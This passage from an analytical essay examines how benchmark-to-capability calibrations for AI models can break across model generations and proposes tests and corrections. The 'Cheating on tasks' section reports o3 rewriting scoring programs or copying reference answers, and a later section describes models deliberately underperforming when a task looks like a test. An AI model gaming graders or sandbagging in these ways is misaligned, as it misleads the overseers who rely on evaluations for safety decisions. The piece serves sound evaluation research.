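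Some of the uncertainty is left out of the calculation. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Posterior draws could include this uncertainty only if someone wrote each interpretation as a model and gave it a weight. People with access to the evidence could do that and publish the resulting range without revealing what was redacted.

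## Why the calibration can fail on a new generation of models

Every estimate so far has depended on the assumption that the relation between proxy and target in the training set also holds for the new case. The sea-level model assumes that each species preferred the same elevation a thousand years ago as it does today. Anyone who places GPT-6.2 Astra on a curve fitted mostly to older models assumes that the curve fits Astra as well. If it doesn't, posterior draws won't show the problem, because every draw relies on the same wrong assumption.

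### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have the same problem when they give one test to several groups of people. A test has *measurement invariance* if people with equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal definition, which dates from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ the ability, y any value of that ability, g the group and F the cumulative distribution function. For AI, ξ is the capability C, and g can be the model's generation. Once we know a model's capability, also knowing its generation should not change what scores we expect. Newer models can still score higher on average, as long as greater capability accounts for the whole difference.

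Sühr and colleagues argue that a comparison between groups isn't valid without measurement invariance. When invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the ability differs in kind between the groups. They are mainly concerned with human tests given to AI models, but they extend the argument to benchmarks that compare one AI model with another.

On a logistic curve, invariance can fail in the difficulty, the slope or the noise, and the damage is different in each case.

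Suppose ARC-AGI is 5 points easier for new models than for equally capable old ones. The old curve then places every new model 5 points too high. Comparisons among the new models remain correct, but the gap between the generations is 5 points too wide. Fitting one curve to both generations doesn't correct this. If the fitted difficulty is halfway between the true difficulties for the two generations, the curve places old models 2.5 points too low and new ones 2.5 points too high, so the gap is still 5 points too wide.

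A change in slope stretches or compresses the scale around the benchmark's difficulty:

estimated C − D = (α_new / α_old) × (true C − D)

If the slope for new models is 0.15 instead of 0.21, a model 10 points above the evaluation's difficulty appears to be 7.1 points above it, and a model 20 points above appears 14.3 above. The error is zero for a model at the difficulty and largest for the strongest models. It also affects comparisons between new models.

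If a benchmark's scores are noisier for new models than for old ones, the interval will be too narrow, though the estimate will have no systematic error. If the scores scatter twice as widely, a nominal 90% interval contains the true capability only about 59% of the time. Evaluators who combine the benchmark with others will also give it four times the weight they should.

Slopes may be the least stable of these parameters. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gave 102 language models the same maths questions in 11 languages and fitted the curves separately for each language. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between languages was 0.53 on which questions were hardest, but only 0.19 on which had the steepest slopes. This is only a parallel, because translating a test is different from testing a new generation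 of models. But if slopes are as unstable across generations, the strongest models will have the least reliable estimates, because they are furthest from the difficulty of most benchmarks.

### Trees that stopped following temperature

Climate science has a well-known example of a relation that changed. At cold northern sites, warmth limits tree growth, so the width and density of tree rings record summer temperature. Growth followed temperature well between 1880 and 1960. After that, according to *A Laser Photoacoustic Analysis of Residual CO2 and H2O in Larch Stems*, the correlation broke down at high latitudes, where rings got narrower as temperatures kept rising. Researchers call this the *divergence problem*.

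One proposed cause is drought. *Extreme Growth Increments Reveal Local and Regional Climatic Signals* reports that, across Alaska, some trees grew faster as the climate warmed and others grew more slowly. Warming had put the slower trees under drought stress, so their growth now depended more on rain than on warmth. A transfer function fitted when cold limited growth would estimate a cold summer from the narrow ring of a drought-stressed tree.

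Another possible cause is that trees now grow in conditions that did not exist in the past, with more carbon dioxide in the air and new kinds of pollution. *Removing the no-analogue bias in modern accelerated tree growth* treats this as a *no-analogue* problem, in which some cases are too unlike the others for the calibration to give a sound estimate. The modern trees are the unusual cases here, and they make up the training set, so the error passes into estimates for earlier centuries. Correcting this error makes the reconstructed medieval droughts more severe.

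Some apparent divergence came from the researchers' methods. *Beyond maximum density* says that later work traced early reports of divergence at Torneträsk, in northern Scandinavia, to how the tree-ring records had been put together. It also cites reconstructions that diverged from temperature in the west of Scotland but not in the east. Evidently, the same warming can change the relation between tree rings and temperature at one site and not at another.

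A good overall fit can hide a recent change. *Revising Alpine summer temperatures since 881 CE* reports a correlation of 0.8 between the density of larch wood from the Swiss Alps and measured temperatures, which is very high for a natural proxy. But since 2010 the density has not kept up with the warming. Its correlations with rain and drought haven't shifted so far, so drought stress is not an obvious explanation.

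Reconstructions from diverging trees underestimate recent warmth. We can detect this error today by comparing them with thermometer records, but there are no such records for medieval times. If trees also stopped responding to extra warmth in a warm medieval century, the reconstruction would be too cool in the period that people want to compare with the present. The choice of method also matters most in warm periods. In *The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions*, the average of an ensemble of reconstructions follows the thermometer records well from the late nineteenth century to about 1990, but the individual reconstructions differ substantially on the warming since the 1980s.

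In one respect, AI evaluators are worse off than climate scientists, who had thermometers running when the relation changed. For the newest AI models, evaluators usually have only a handful of outside measurements, which arrive after the benchmark scores.

### What changes between generations of AI models

#### Training aimed at testable tasks

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best on tasks where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. These tasks are also easy to use in benchmarks, so developers and benchmark builders tend to choose the same kinds of task.

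*How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, argues that METR's time horizon measures what AI companies are already working on, and so is unlikely to generalise to other work. It doesn't accuse the companies of training for the plot. Most of the tasks in the range that mattered for leading models were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI has openly targeted both in training its Codex models. The range held only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

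Training of this kind also produces real ability, so a model that has practised thousands of security puzzles is probably better at security. The calibration fails only if the score rises by more than the target does. The size of that difference depends on the target, and there may be no error for a company that wants help with security puzzles.

#### New inference methods and tools

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-preview scores 135.8 on the index, while a version of GPT-4o released five weeks earlier scores 129.1. At the slower rate, that gain would take more than a year.

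The jump could be a real gain in capability, a change in the relation between score and capability, or both. Long reasoning helps on a maths competition, where the question contains all the information needed, but it may help less with office work, where only a colleague knows the missing information. We can't tell which explanation is right from a curve fitted to models that answered at once, because none of them could reason for longer. The software around a model causes the same problem, as with GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

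#### Leaked test material

The questions in a public benchmark stay the same while copies and discussions of them spread online. A model trained this year is therefore more likely to have been trained on them than one from when the benchmark came out, so the benchmark gets easier with each new generation.

Comparing results on public and private tasks can help detect leaked tasks, but a gap between them isn't proof of a leak. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped on METR's private tasks, but nearly all of the drop came from five public tasks of one specialised kind, which Anthropic said it had not trained on.

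#### Saturation

Even if a saturated benchmark still follows its old curve, new models are on the flat part, where small flaws in the analysis have large effects. For example, METR removed a slope penalty that had distorted its time-horizon estimates more for recent models than for earlier ones.

Replacing a saturated suite can shift the estimates for older and newer models in opposite directions. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. This made the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 2.4 to 3.6 times as large as before, although the models had not changed. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to random noise between runs.

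#### Cheating on tasks

A model can pass a task without having the ability the task is meant to measure if it rewrites the scoring program or finds and copies the reference answer. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on a suite of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a broader suite. The rate was higher on the research tasks partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function. Cheating can therefore distort scores on one benchmark much more than on another.

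Finding a loophole also takes some skill, so the problem may hardly exist in the older models that supplied the calibration. Suppose a new model would honestly pass half the tasks, and cheats undetected on a fifth of the ones it would otherwise fail. Its score rises from 50% to 60%. Counting every detected cheat as a failure removes the inflation from those cheats, but it can make the score too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

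#### Recognising tests or underperforming on them

A model may perform below its ability when a task looks like a test, which makes the capability estimate too low. If this happens on every task that looks like a test, all the results will be too low, and their agreement won't show that the estimate is accurate. Results from older models that didn't behave this way provide no basis for correcting the error.

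### Checkable tasks and judgement

METR's November 2026 update found that models were still improving exponentially on some tasks that a computer can check, but were much weaker on tasks that need judgement. The models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows a similar pattern. METR considers the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a task that involves training a small language model quickly, but thinks it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

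These findings matter most if the target is the ability to do AI research, which takes both kinds of skill. A score from checkable tasks measures only one of them, so a transfer function based on that score alone will overrate a model that has improved only on checkable tasks.

The findings don't establish that the relation has changed. If judgement has always lagged behind by the same amount, a calibration on older models would already include the lag, and its predictions would still be right. The relation would have changed only if the lag had grown, and checking that would require older models' results on the same judgement tasks. The evaluation-design task could also miss a real improvement, because when no model produces anything useful, they all score at the bottom of the scale.

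Whether a computer can check the work doesn't seem to fully explain which tasks AI agents do well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Much of that code can be tested automatically, so something else must also make the work hard, perhaps the size of the existing software or the amount of context it requires.

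*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) comes closer to testing for a change over time. Naam converted index values into METR-style time horizons and compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

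The second finding matters more, because a changed relation would produce a growing gap. But it covers only four months and relies on 80% horizons, which can differ more than twentyfold between statistical models of the same data. Converting index values to horizons adds further error. I think Naam's comparison is a good reason to collect the same internal measurements for several more model generations, but weak evidence about how fast the relation is changing.

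### Score shifts within a release line

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested the common assumption that a new model in a familiar series will behave much like the last one. It covered three generations of each of four open model series (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All 12 models answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three versions of the prompt.

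Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one generation to the next. Chance alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points, assuming for simplicity that the results were independent. The average change stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when Fan and colleagues left out any one test or series. Of the 40 changes, 19 were decreases. Qwen's score on the truthfulness test, for example, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

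So a score from one generation is a poor guide to the next, at least for these tests and for models of up to 12 billion parameters. This is a problem for any statistical method that uses data from a model's predecessors to estimate its score. The Policy Lab's four-axis index, for instance, uses a prior that each release improves on the last. That prior is reasonable for capability, but it would have been wrong almost half the time for the traits in this audit.

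However, a changed score doesn't by itself mean that the test relates differently to the trait. The third Qwen model may really be less truthful than the second, in which case the test worked as intended. Or the model may have answered in a form that the marking handled badly. The testers limited every answer to 64 tokens, and one of the three prompts asked for some reasoning first, with the last letter in the reply counted as the answer. A newer model that reasons at greater length could reach that limit before giving its choice. That would be a failure of invariance, but nobody can now check whether it happened, because Fan and colleagues kept only the totals and not the answers to individual questions.

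### The cost of ten unearned points

The size of the harm depends on the benchmark. The imaginary model from the earlier example scored 72% on ARC-AGI. If ten of those percentage points were unearned, whether from a leak, a loophole or narrow training, its score should have been 62%, and the capability estimate is too high by

(ln(0.72 / 0.28) − ln(0.62 / 0.38)) / 0.21 = 2.2 points

On WeirdML, an unearned rise from 49% to 59% does more damage, because the slope is shallower:

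(ln(0.59 / 0.41) − ln(0.49 / 0.51)) / 0.08 = 5.0 points

At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, the first error equals about two months of progress, and the second more than four. The same inflation causes a larger error near the ceiling. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 85% to 95% adds 5.8 points, or about five months.

Score inflation shared by all models largely cancels on Epoch AI's index, but inflation that began after GPT-5, the later of the two reference models, does not. If this later inflation stays constant, it adds a single step to the trend, but if it grows, it changes the apparent speed of progress. For example, if every benchmark behaved like ARC-AGI in the middle of its curve, and each year's models gained another ten unearned percentage points, about 2.2 of the 14 index points a year, or 15% of the measured progress, would be spurious.

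Combining benchmarks does not remove the bias if all their scores are inflated. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML scores are both ten points too high, the combined estimate is about 2.6 points too high, while its stated error remains about 1.95. A nominal 90% interval would then contain the true capability only about 62% of the time. With ten benchmarks like ARC-AGI, each inflated by the same amount, the stated error shrinks to 0.67 but the bias stays at 2.2, so the interval would contain the true capability only about 5% of the time.

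## Testing for an unstable calibration and correcting it

Suppose every benchmark places a new generation of models b points too high on the capability scale. For each benchmark k, the logistic curve then gives the expected score m as

ln(m / (1 − m)) = α_k(C + b − D_k)

Lowering the capability by any amount x and raising the inflation by the same amount leaves every expected score unchanged:

α_k((C − x) + (b + x) − D_k) = α_k(C + b − D_k)

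The scores therefore determine only C + b, the sum of capability and inflation. If every benchmark score implies a capability of 150, the model could have a capability of 150 and no inflation, or a capability of 145 and 5 points of inflation. Both combinations predict 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML, and no number of additional benchmarks with the same inflation would distinguish them. That requires an outside measure that the inflation doesn't affect, such as graded office work.

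Uneven inflation can be detected by comparing benchmarks across enough models. Ten unearned percentage points would raise the capability estimate from ARC-AGI by about 2 points and the one from WeirdML by about 5, so the two estimates would drift about 3 points apart. For one model, the gap between them has an error of 5.4 points, so the drift would not be detectable. Averaged over about 15 new models, the gap would be two standard errors from zero.

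### Predicting new models from old curves

The most direct test is to fit the benchmark curves on older models only and predict the scores of newer ones. A new model's capability is unknown, so evaluators estimate it from its scores on half of the benchmarks and use the old curves to predict its scores on the other half. They do the same for older models left out of the fit. If the typical error is 5 percentage points for older models and 9 for newer ones, the old curves are no longer consistent with one another for newer models.

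The split between training and held-out models has to follow release dates, because with a random split most held-out models would have a closely related model in the training set.

Moving the cut-off date forward one release at a time gives several tests instead of one. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a related exercise with an internal version of Epoch's index. Anthropic refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The same refits can show how far a model's value moves after its release. If values typically move by 4 points within a year, a release-day interval of ±2 points is too narrow.

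None of this detects inflation that raises all of a new model's scores uniformly, because it just raises the model's estimated capability. To detect it, evaluators have to predict a result outside the index. They could use older models to fit a curve from index value to the share of freelance projects accepted, then predict that share for the next generation. If the new models repeatedly fall short of the prediction, inflation is a likely explanation. The curve could also be wrong at index values that no older model had reached, so it helps to include small new models whose index values match those of older flagships.

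### Comparing benchmarks at equal capability

Evaluators can also fit the curves separately to each generation of models and compare the parameters. Each fit has its own zero and unit, so a shift in all the difficulties isn't evidence of a change, but a shift in the gaps between them can be. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally hard for older models but ARC-AGI is 5 points easier than WeirdML for newer ones, at least one of them has changed.

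A more sensitive test compares the scores of older and newer models of equal capability, one benchmark at a time. Exam researchers call a difference in scores between such groups *differential item functioning*. Suppose that, at a capability of 145, older models average 50% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and newer models average 60%. The benchmark is then easier for the newer models by about 2 points on the capability scale.

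Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ran this test on a capability scale built to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. The statistical model for a score s is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d − γc) + ε

Here θ is capability, a is the slope, d is the difficulty and ε is noise. The indicator c is 1 for models in the later group and 0 for the others, so γ is the shift in difficulty between the groups. A likelihood-ratio test compares the fit with and without γ. Zhu adds a squared term in θ before adding γ, because newer models are more capable on average and closer to the ceiling, where a slightly wrong curve could look like a difference between the groups.

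Zhu uses ten benchmarks to anchor the scale. When models were grouped by calendar year of release, nine of the ten had enough data to test, and six of those nine behaved differently for later models, including GPQA Diamond and the general-knowledge test MMLU. Zhu regards this as consistent with leaked questions, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

A more direct test for leaks is to compare models released before the benchmark with those released after it, since the earlier models can hardly have memorised unpublished questions. Seven of the ten benchmarks were older than nearly all the models, so they had no earlier group to compare. The other three, WeirdML, a mock competition exam and METR's time-horizon suite, all failed this test. WeirdML and the mock exam had passed the calendar-year test, while METR's suite had too little data for it. Only one of the ten benchmarks,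 a set of hard maths problems called MATH Level 5, passed every test for which it had enough data.

When so many benchmarks fail the test, it is hard to tell which ones changed in difficulty, because the test matches models on a capability estimated from the same benchmarks. If most of them have become easier, the estimate rises, and an unchanged benchmark appears to have become harder. Evaluators need at least one benchmark that they have independent reasons to trust, such as a private one with fresh questions.

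A difference in scores at equal overall capability can also reflect a real difference in skill. Epoch AI found that Claude models are relatively strong in software, so a new generation with many Claude models could make software benchmarks look easier even without a leak.

### Coverage and the spread of transformed scores

If the calibration curves hold, about 90% of new results should fall inside their 90% intervals. With 20 independent results, we would expect two misses. Five or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so five misses is a reasonable threshold for suspecting that the curves do not hold. If the real coverage were 70%, we would reach that threshold about three quarters of the time. Twenty scores from two models don't count as 20 independent results, because scores from the same model share errors.

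Coverage uses only whether a result fell inside the interval. The *probability integral transform* also uses where it fell:

u = P(predicted score ≤ observed score)

A result at the median of its predictive distribution has u = 0.5, and one far above the prediction has u close to 1. If the predictions are well calibrated, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them lie between 0.25 and 0.75. With normal distributions, intervals twice as wide as they should be would put 82% of the values in that range, and intervals half as wide as they should be would put only 26% there. If the values cluster near 1, the new models are scoring higher than predicted.

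In the four-axis model, the values clustered in the middle, so its intervals were wider than the scores required, which is safer than being too narrow. But the model fitted four abilities to an average of only about six scores per test-taker. If the check used those same scores, the predictions would lie close to them partly because the model had been fitted to them. The check also pooled all generations. A histogram of held-out scores for the newest models alone would better test whether the calibration still works.

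### Screening for models without a precedent

The sea-level researchers also had a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. An earlier study of the same two cores had measured how much each layer's mix of species differed from the modern samples, using the Bray-Curtis dissimilarity:

dissimilarity = Σ|p_l − q_l| / Σ(p_l + q_l)

Here p_l and q_l are the shares of species l in the two samples. The dissimilarity is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no species in common. If one sample is 60% species A, 30% B and 10% C, and the other is 40%, 30% and 30%, the dissimilarity is 0.2.

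The cut-off was the 20th percentile of the dissimilarities among the 14,706 pairs of the 172 modern samples. Cahill and colleagues gave no elevation for layers that had no modern sample within this distance. A modern sample has about 34 others within it on average, so the rule excludes only very unusual layers.

Applying the same formula to benchmark scores would mostly flag strong models, because they score higher on every benchmark. The comparison should instead use the part of each score that overall capability doesn't explain. This can be done in four steps.

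1. Estimate the new model's capability with the old curves.
2. For each benchmark, subtract the expected score from the actual score and divide by the standard deviation of such misses among older models. Call the result z.
3. Calculate the distance to every earlier model, √(average of (z_new − z_old)²), over the benchmarks they share, and keep the smallest.
4. Flag the new model if this distance is larger than 95% of earlier models had to their own nearest predecessor.

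Suppose a new model has z values of +2 on each of two coding tests and −2 on each of two tests of judgement. Its nearest predecessor has 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4 on the same four tests. The distance between them is about 1.7. If 95% of earlier models had a predecessor within 1.2, the new model has no good precedent.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a miss on a noisy benchmark count for less. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, uses a similar measure to judge whether a simulator's settings are plausible. This measure is the squared misfit divided by the sum of two variances, one for measurement error and one for the expected faults in the simulator. *Discussion* also describes a version that allows for correlations between the faults, but notes that it requires much more detailed prior assumptions. With benchmarks, ignoring those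 correlations would count one unusual strength in coding several times.

The rule would miss uniform inflation, which leaves the z values unchanged. It would also miss a familiar pattern with a new cause, such as high coding scores that used to come from skill and now come from exploiting loopholes. A model whose index value is above the old record can also have an ordinary pattern, so evaluators should check separately whether the value is above that record.

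### Linking generations through common tasks

New benchmarks replace old ones, so keeping a common scale requires some tasks that both older and newer models have taken. Exam boards do this by repeating some questions in different years. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) analysed the two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard of open models in separate studies. One proposal is to keep a set of anchor questions fixed from one leaderboard to the next, so that both can share a scale.

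Evaluators link two separate fits by shifting one scale so that the common tasks have the same average difficulty in both. If the units differ, they also stretch the scale. A change in the difficulty of any common task therefore shifts the link. Suppose one of ten common benchmarks has leaked, making it 6 points easier for new models. The link then places every new model 0.6 points too high. If six of the ten have leaked to the same degree, the error is 3.6 points, or about three months of progress at the recent pace.

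Zhu used ten anchor benchmarks to link models from before and after 1 July 2024. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from each side of that date, and the scores of later models had to have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points, which ruled out saturated tests. Zhu fitted the curves for these ten benchmarks first, then held them fixed while estimating everything else. This stops recent benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any defect in an anchor affects every later estimate.

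Refitting the scale without the six anchors flagged by calendar year hardly changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998), but it changed the distances between models much more. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 59% a year with all ten anchors and by about 32% without the six. With a method that accounts for the uncertainty in capability, the difference between the two rates was smaller, and its 95% interval included zero.

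Comparing rankings is a poor test of a link. Dropping one anchor at a time and recording how far the new models' estimates move is better, but it works only if the remaining anchors are sound. Three of the four anchors that Zhu kept had failed the other test.

Anthropic's internal index has a weaker link to public data. Most of the roughly 300 models in the fit come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the several hundred benchmarks are Anthropic's own. The system card calls the connection between internal and public results "sparse", based on few shared evaluations and models, and Anthropic warns that its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's. If only four benchmarks connected the two sets, and each had an independent linking error of 3 points, the link would have an error of 1.5 points. That error would shift all the internal models' scores equally, so comparisons among them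 would still be sound.

Most of the index's benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened that model's error bars. Anthropic calculated the bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread across such subsamples is only half the standard error from drawing a fresh set of benchmarks. The published bars therefore probably understate how much the choice of benchmarks matters, which Anthropic names as its greatest uncertainty.

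### Letting the calibration drift

If the tests find a change, the simplest correction is to let each benchmark's difficulty move from one generation to the next:

D_k,g = D_k,g−1 + u, with u ~ Normal(0, ω²)

Here g is the generation and ω is the typical size of a step. With ω = 1.5 points, a difficulty last tied to the anchors four generations ago has an extra standard deviation of 3 points. Calibrations therefore count for less as they age, and nobody has to set an expiry date.

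The difficulties can't all drift freely, because a fall in every difficulty has the same effect on scores as a rise in every model's capability. Software usually requires a constraint, and a common choice is to make the steps average zero across benchmarks. This assumes there is no uniform inflation. It is better to hold the difficulty of a trusted private benchmark fixed, or to include outside results.

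### An offset for each generation

A *generation-specific offset* adds the uniform part of the inflation, b, to the statistical model with its own prior. Suppose evaluators think the inflation could be positive or negative and choose a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3. Until outside results arrive, this leaves the estimates unchanged and only increases their error. For an AI model whose benchmarks have a combined error of 1.95, the total error becomes √(1.95² + 3²), or about 3.6.

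Then three models from the new generation get outside results, already converted to the capability scale. The benchmark readings are higher than these results by 7, 2 and 6 points, an average of 5. If each gap has an independent error of 4, the average has an error of 2.3. Combining it with the prior gives an offset of 3.1, with an error of 1.8. Evaluators would subtract 3.1 points from the next model of that generation and report an error of 2.7. Three outside results are enough to remove a good part of the bias, though the prior still affects the estimate.

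### A discrepancy term and what it needs

Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced a more flexible correction in 2001, for computer simulations that don't quite match the physical systems they represent. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes it as

observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

η is the simulator's prediction for input x and parameters θ, and ε is measurement noise. The *discrepancy*, δ, is the systematic gap between simulator and reality. Nobody knows its shape, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian-process prior, a probability distribution over smooth curves, centred on zero. In AI evaluation, η would be the old benchmark curve and θ would include the new model's capability.

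*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends such a term when the gaps between data and predictions still form a smooth or correlated pattern after calibration. Gaps that grow steadily with release date would be an example. Random scatter would not justify the term.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied what the term can do, using an imaginary machine. The simulator assumes that work equals efficiency times effort, and the true efficiency is 0.65. Because of friction, the real machine falls further behind as effort increases:

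work = 0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort)

Without a discrepancy term, 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 give an estimated efficiency of 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The estimate is more than six standard deviations from the true value, and taking more measurements reduces the uncertainty without correcting the error.

With a generic discrepancy term, the posterior for efficiency becomes much wider but still misses 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the measured range, are good and improve with more data. At an effort of 6, outside that range, more data from inside it doesn't help. For any efficiency we choose, some curve δ makes up the difference exactly, so the data cannot separate efficiency from δ, just as they cannot separate capability from inflation.

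Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan improved their estimate of the efficiency by using real knowledge about friction. They required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to fall as effort rises. O'Hagan adds that predictions outside the measured range need even better knowledge, because they also depend on how the discrepancy behaves there. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) concludes that every calibration method needs some assumption about the form of the discrepancy to get the parameters right. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) objects that Bayesian calibration methods rely on prior information and lack theoretical guarantees.

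The newest AI models, which people most want to assess, usually lie outside the calibrated range. There, a generic discrepancy term shrinks to zero and the prediction returns to the old curve.

For leaked questions, evaluators have knowledge comparable to the facts about friction. The discrepancy should be zero for models trained before the questions were public and on questions that have stayed private, and positive or zero otherwise. These constraints would be wrong for a model that recognises tests and underperforms on them, since its discrepancy is negative. Evaluators who aren't sure which problem they have should fit both versions and report how much the estimates differ.

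### When to issue no estimate

Some results should stop evaluators from publishing a capability estimate at all:

- The screening rule finds no precedent for the model's pattern of scores, and there are no outside results for models like it.
- Nearly all the scores are close to 0% or 100%, so they give only a bound.
- Dropping one anchor, or one family of benchmarks, moves the estimate by more than its stated error.
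- The intervals for the previous generation missed far too many outside results, and nobody has found out why.
- The posterior for the generation's offset is the same as its prior, and reasonable changes to that prior would change the decision.

The last condition will be common in the weeks after a release, when evaluators have little besides benchmark scores for a new generation of models. They can still publish the scores and any bound the scores support, and say which outside measurement would settle the matter. The sea-level researchers left gaps in their record at the layers that failed the screening, even though they had counted the shells in those layers.

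## Judging whether a model has reached a capability level

A capability level calls for a decision, such as whether to restrict access to a model. To get from a posterior to a decision, evaluators need the probability that the capability C exceeds the threshold T:

p = P(C > T | data)

The probability that a model has reached a capability level is the share of posterior draws in which its capability C is above the threshold T. For a normal posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this probability equals Φ((μ − T) / σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

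### The probability at which action is due

Suppose that acting on a model below the threshold costs E (too early), and failing to act on one above it costs L (too late). Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, and waiting has an expected cost of pL. Acting is cheaper when

p > E / (E + L)

For example, a company plans to restrict access to any model with a capability above 145. Restricting a weaker model would lose $1 million in sales, and leaving a stronger one unrestricted would cause $2 million in damage. The company should then restrict a model once the probability that it is above 145 exceeds 1/3. If the damage were $9 million, the threshold would be 10%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so rough figures are often enough. If the damage grows with capability, the company can calculate the cost of each action in every posterior draw and compare the averages.

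Now take the imaginary model from the earlier example, whose benchmarks pointed to 149.1 and whose work test pointed to 141.

| Evidence and error model | Estimate | Probability of exceeding 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks alone | 149.1 | 0.98 |
| All three tests, independent errors | 146.7 | 0.85 |
| All three, shared benchmark error of 2 | 145.4 | 0.57 |
| All three, shared benchmark error of 4 | 143.5 | 0.28 |
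| All three, shared benchmark error of 8 | 142.0 | 0.14 |
| Work test alone | 141.0 | 0.09 |

With a cut-off of 33%, the same scores lead the company to restrict access if it assumes independent errors, but not if it assumes a shared error of 4. With independent errors, the ARC-AGI score would have to drop from 72% to about 50% to lower the probability by about as much. The assumed size of the shared error can therefore affect the decision more than a rerun of the benchmark.

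The company can average over several sizes instead of picking one. If it considers 2, 4 and 8 equally likely beforehand, the eight-point gap between the tests shifts some weight towards 8, and the averaged probability is again about 0.28. The error model also matters less when delay would be very harmful. With a cut-off of 10%, the company would act in every row except the last.

### What the thresholds say

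Company frameworks define their capability levels in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons. A separate level covers AI that fully automates or "dramatically" accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below that level because it saw no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI and the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

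Other companies set similar thresholds but word them differently. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" biology level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to the additional expected harm from a model's help. Expected harm depends on capability, but also on who has access and what defences exist, so a capability score alone is not enough to place a model on DeepMind's scale.

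Definitions of capability levels also change, so a forecast has to be scored against the wording it was made under. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research.

### The November 2026 findings

In November, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and quotes some of the evidence from Anthropic's system card. Teams had 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

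Mowshowitz asks what result would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Comparing each model only with the last one also makes gradual change easy to miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies partly on such a comparison, noting that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Five modest steps of 1.5 points would add up to 7.5 points, about six months of progress at the recent pace, and a fixed threshold on a common scale would register that total.

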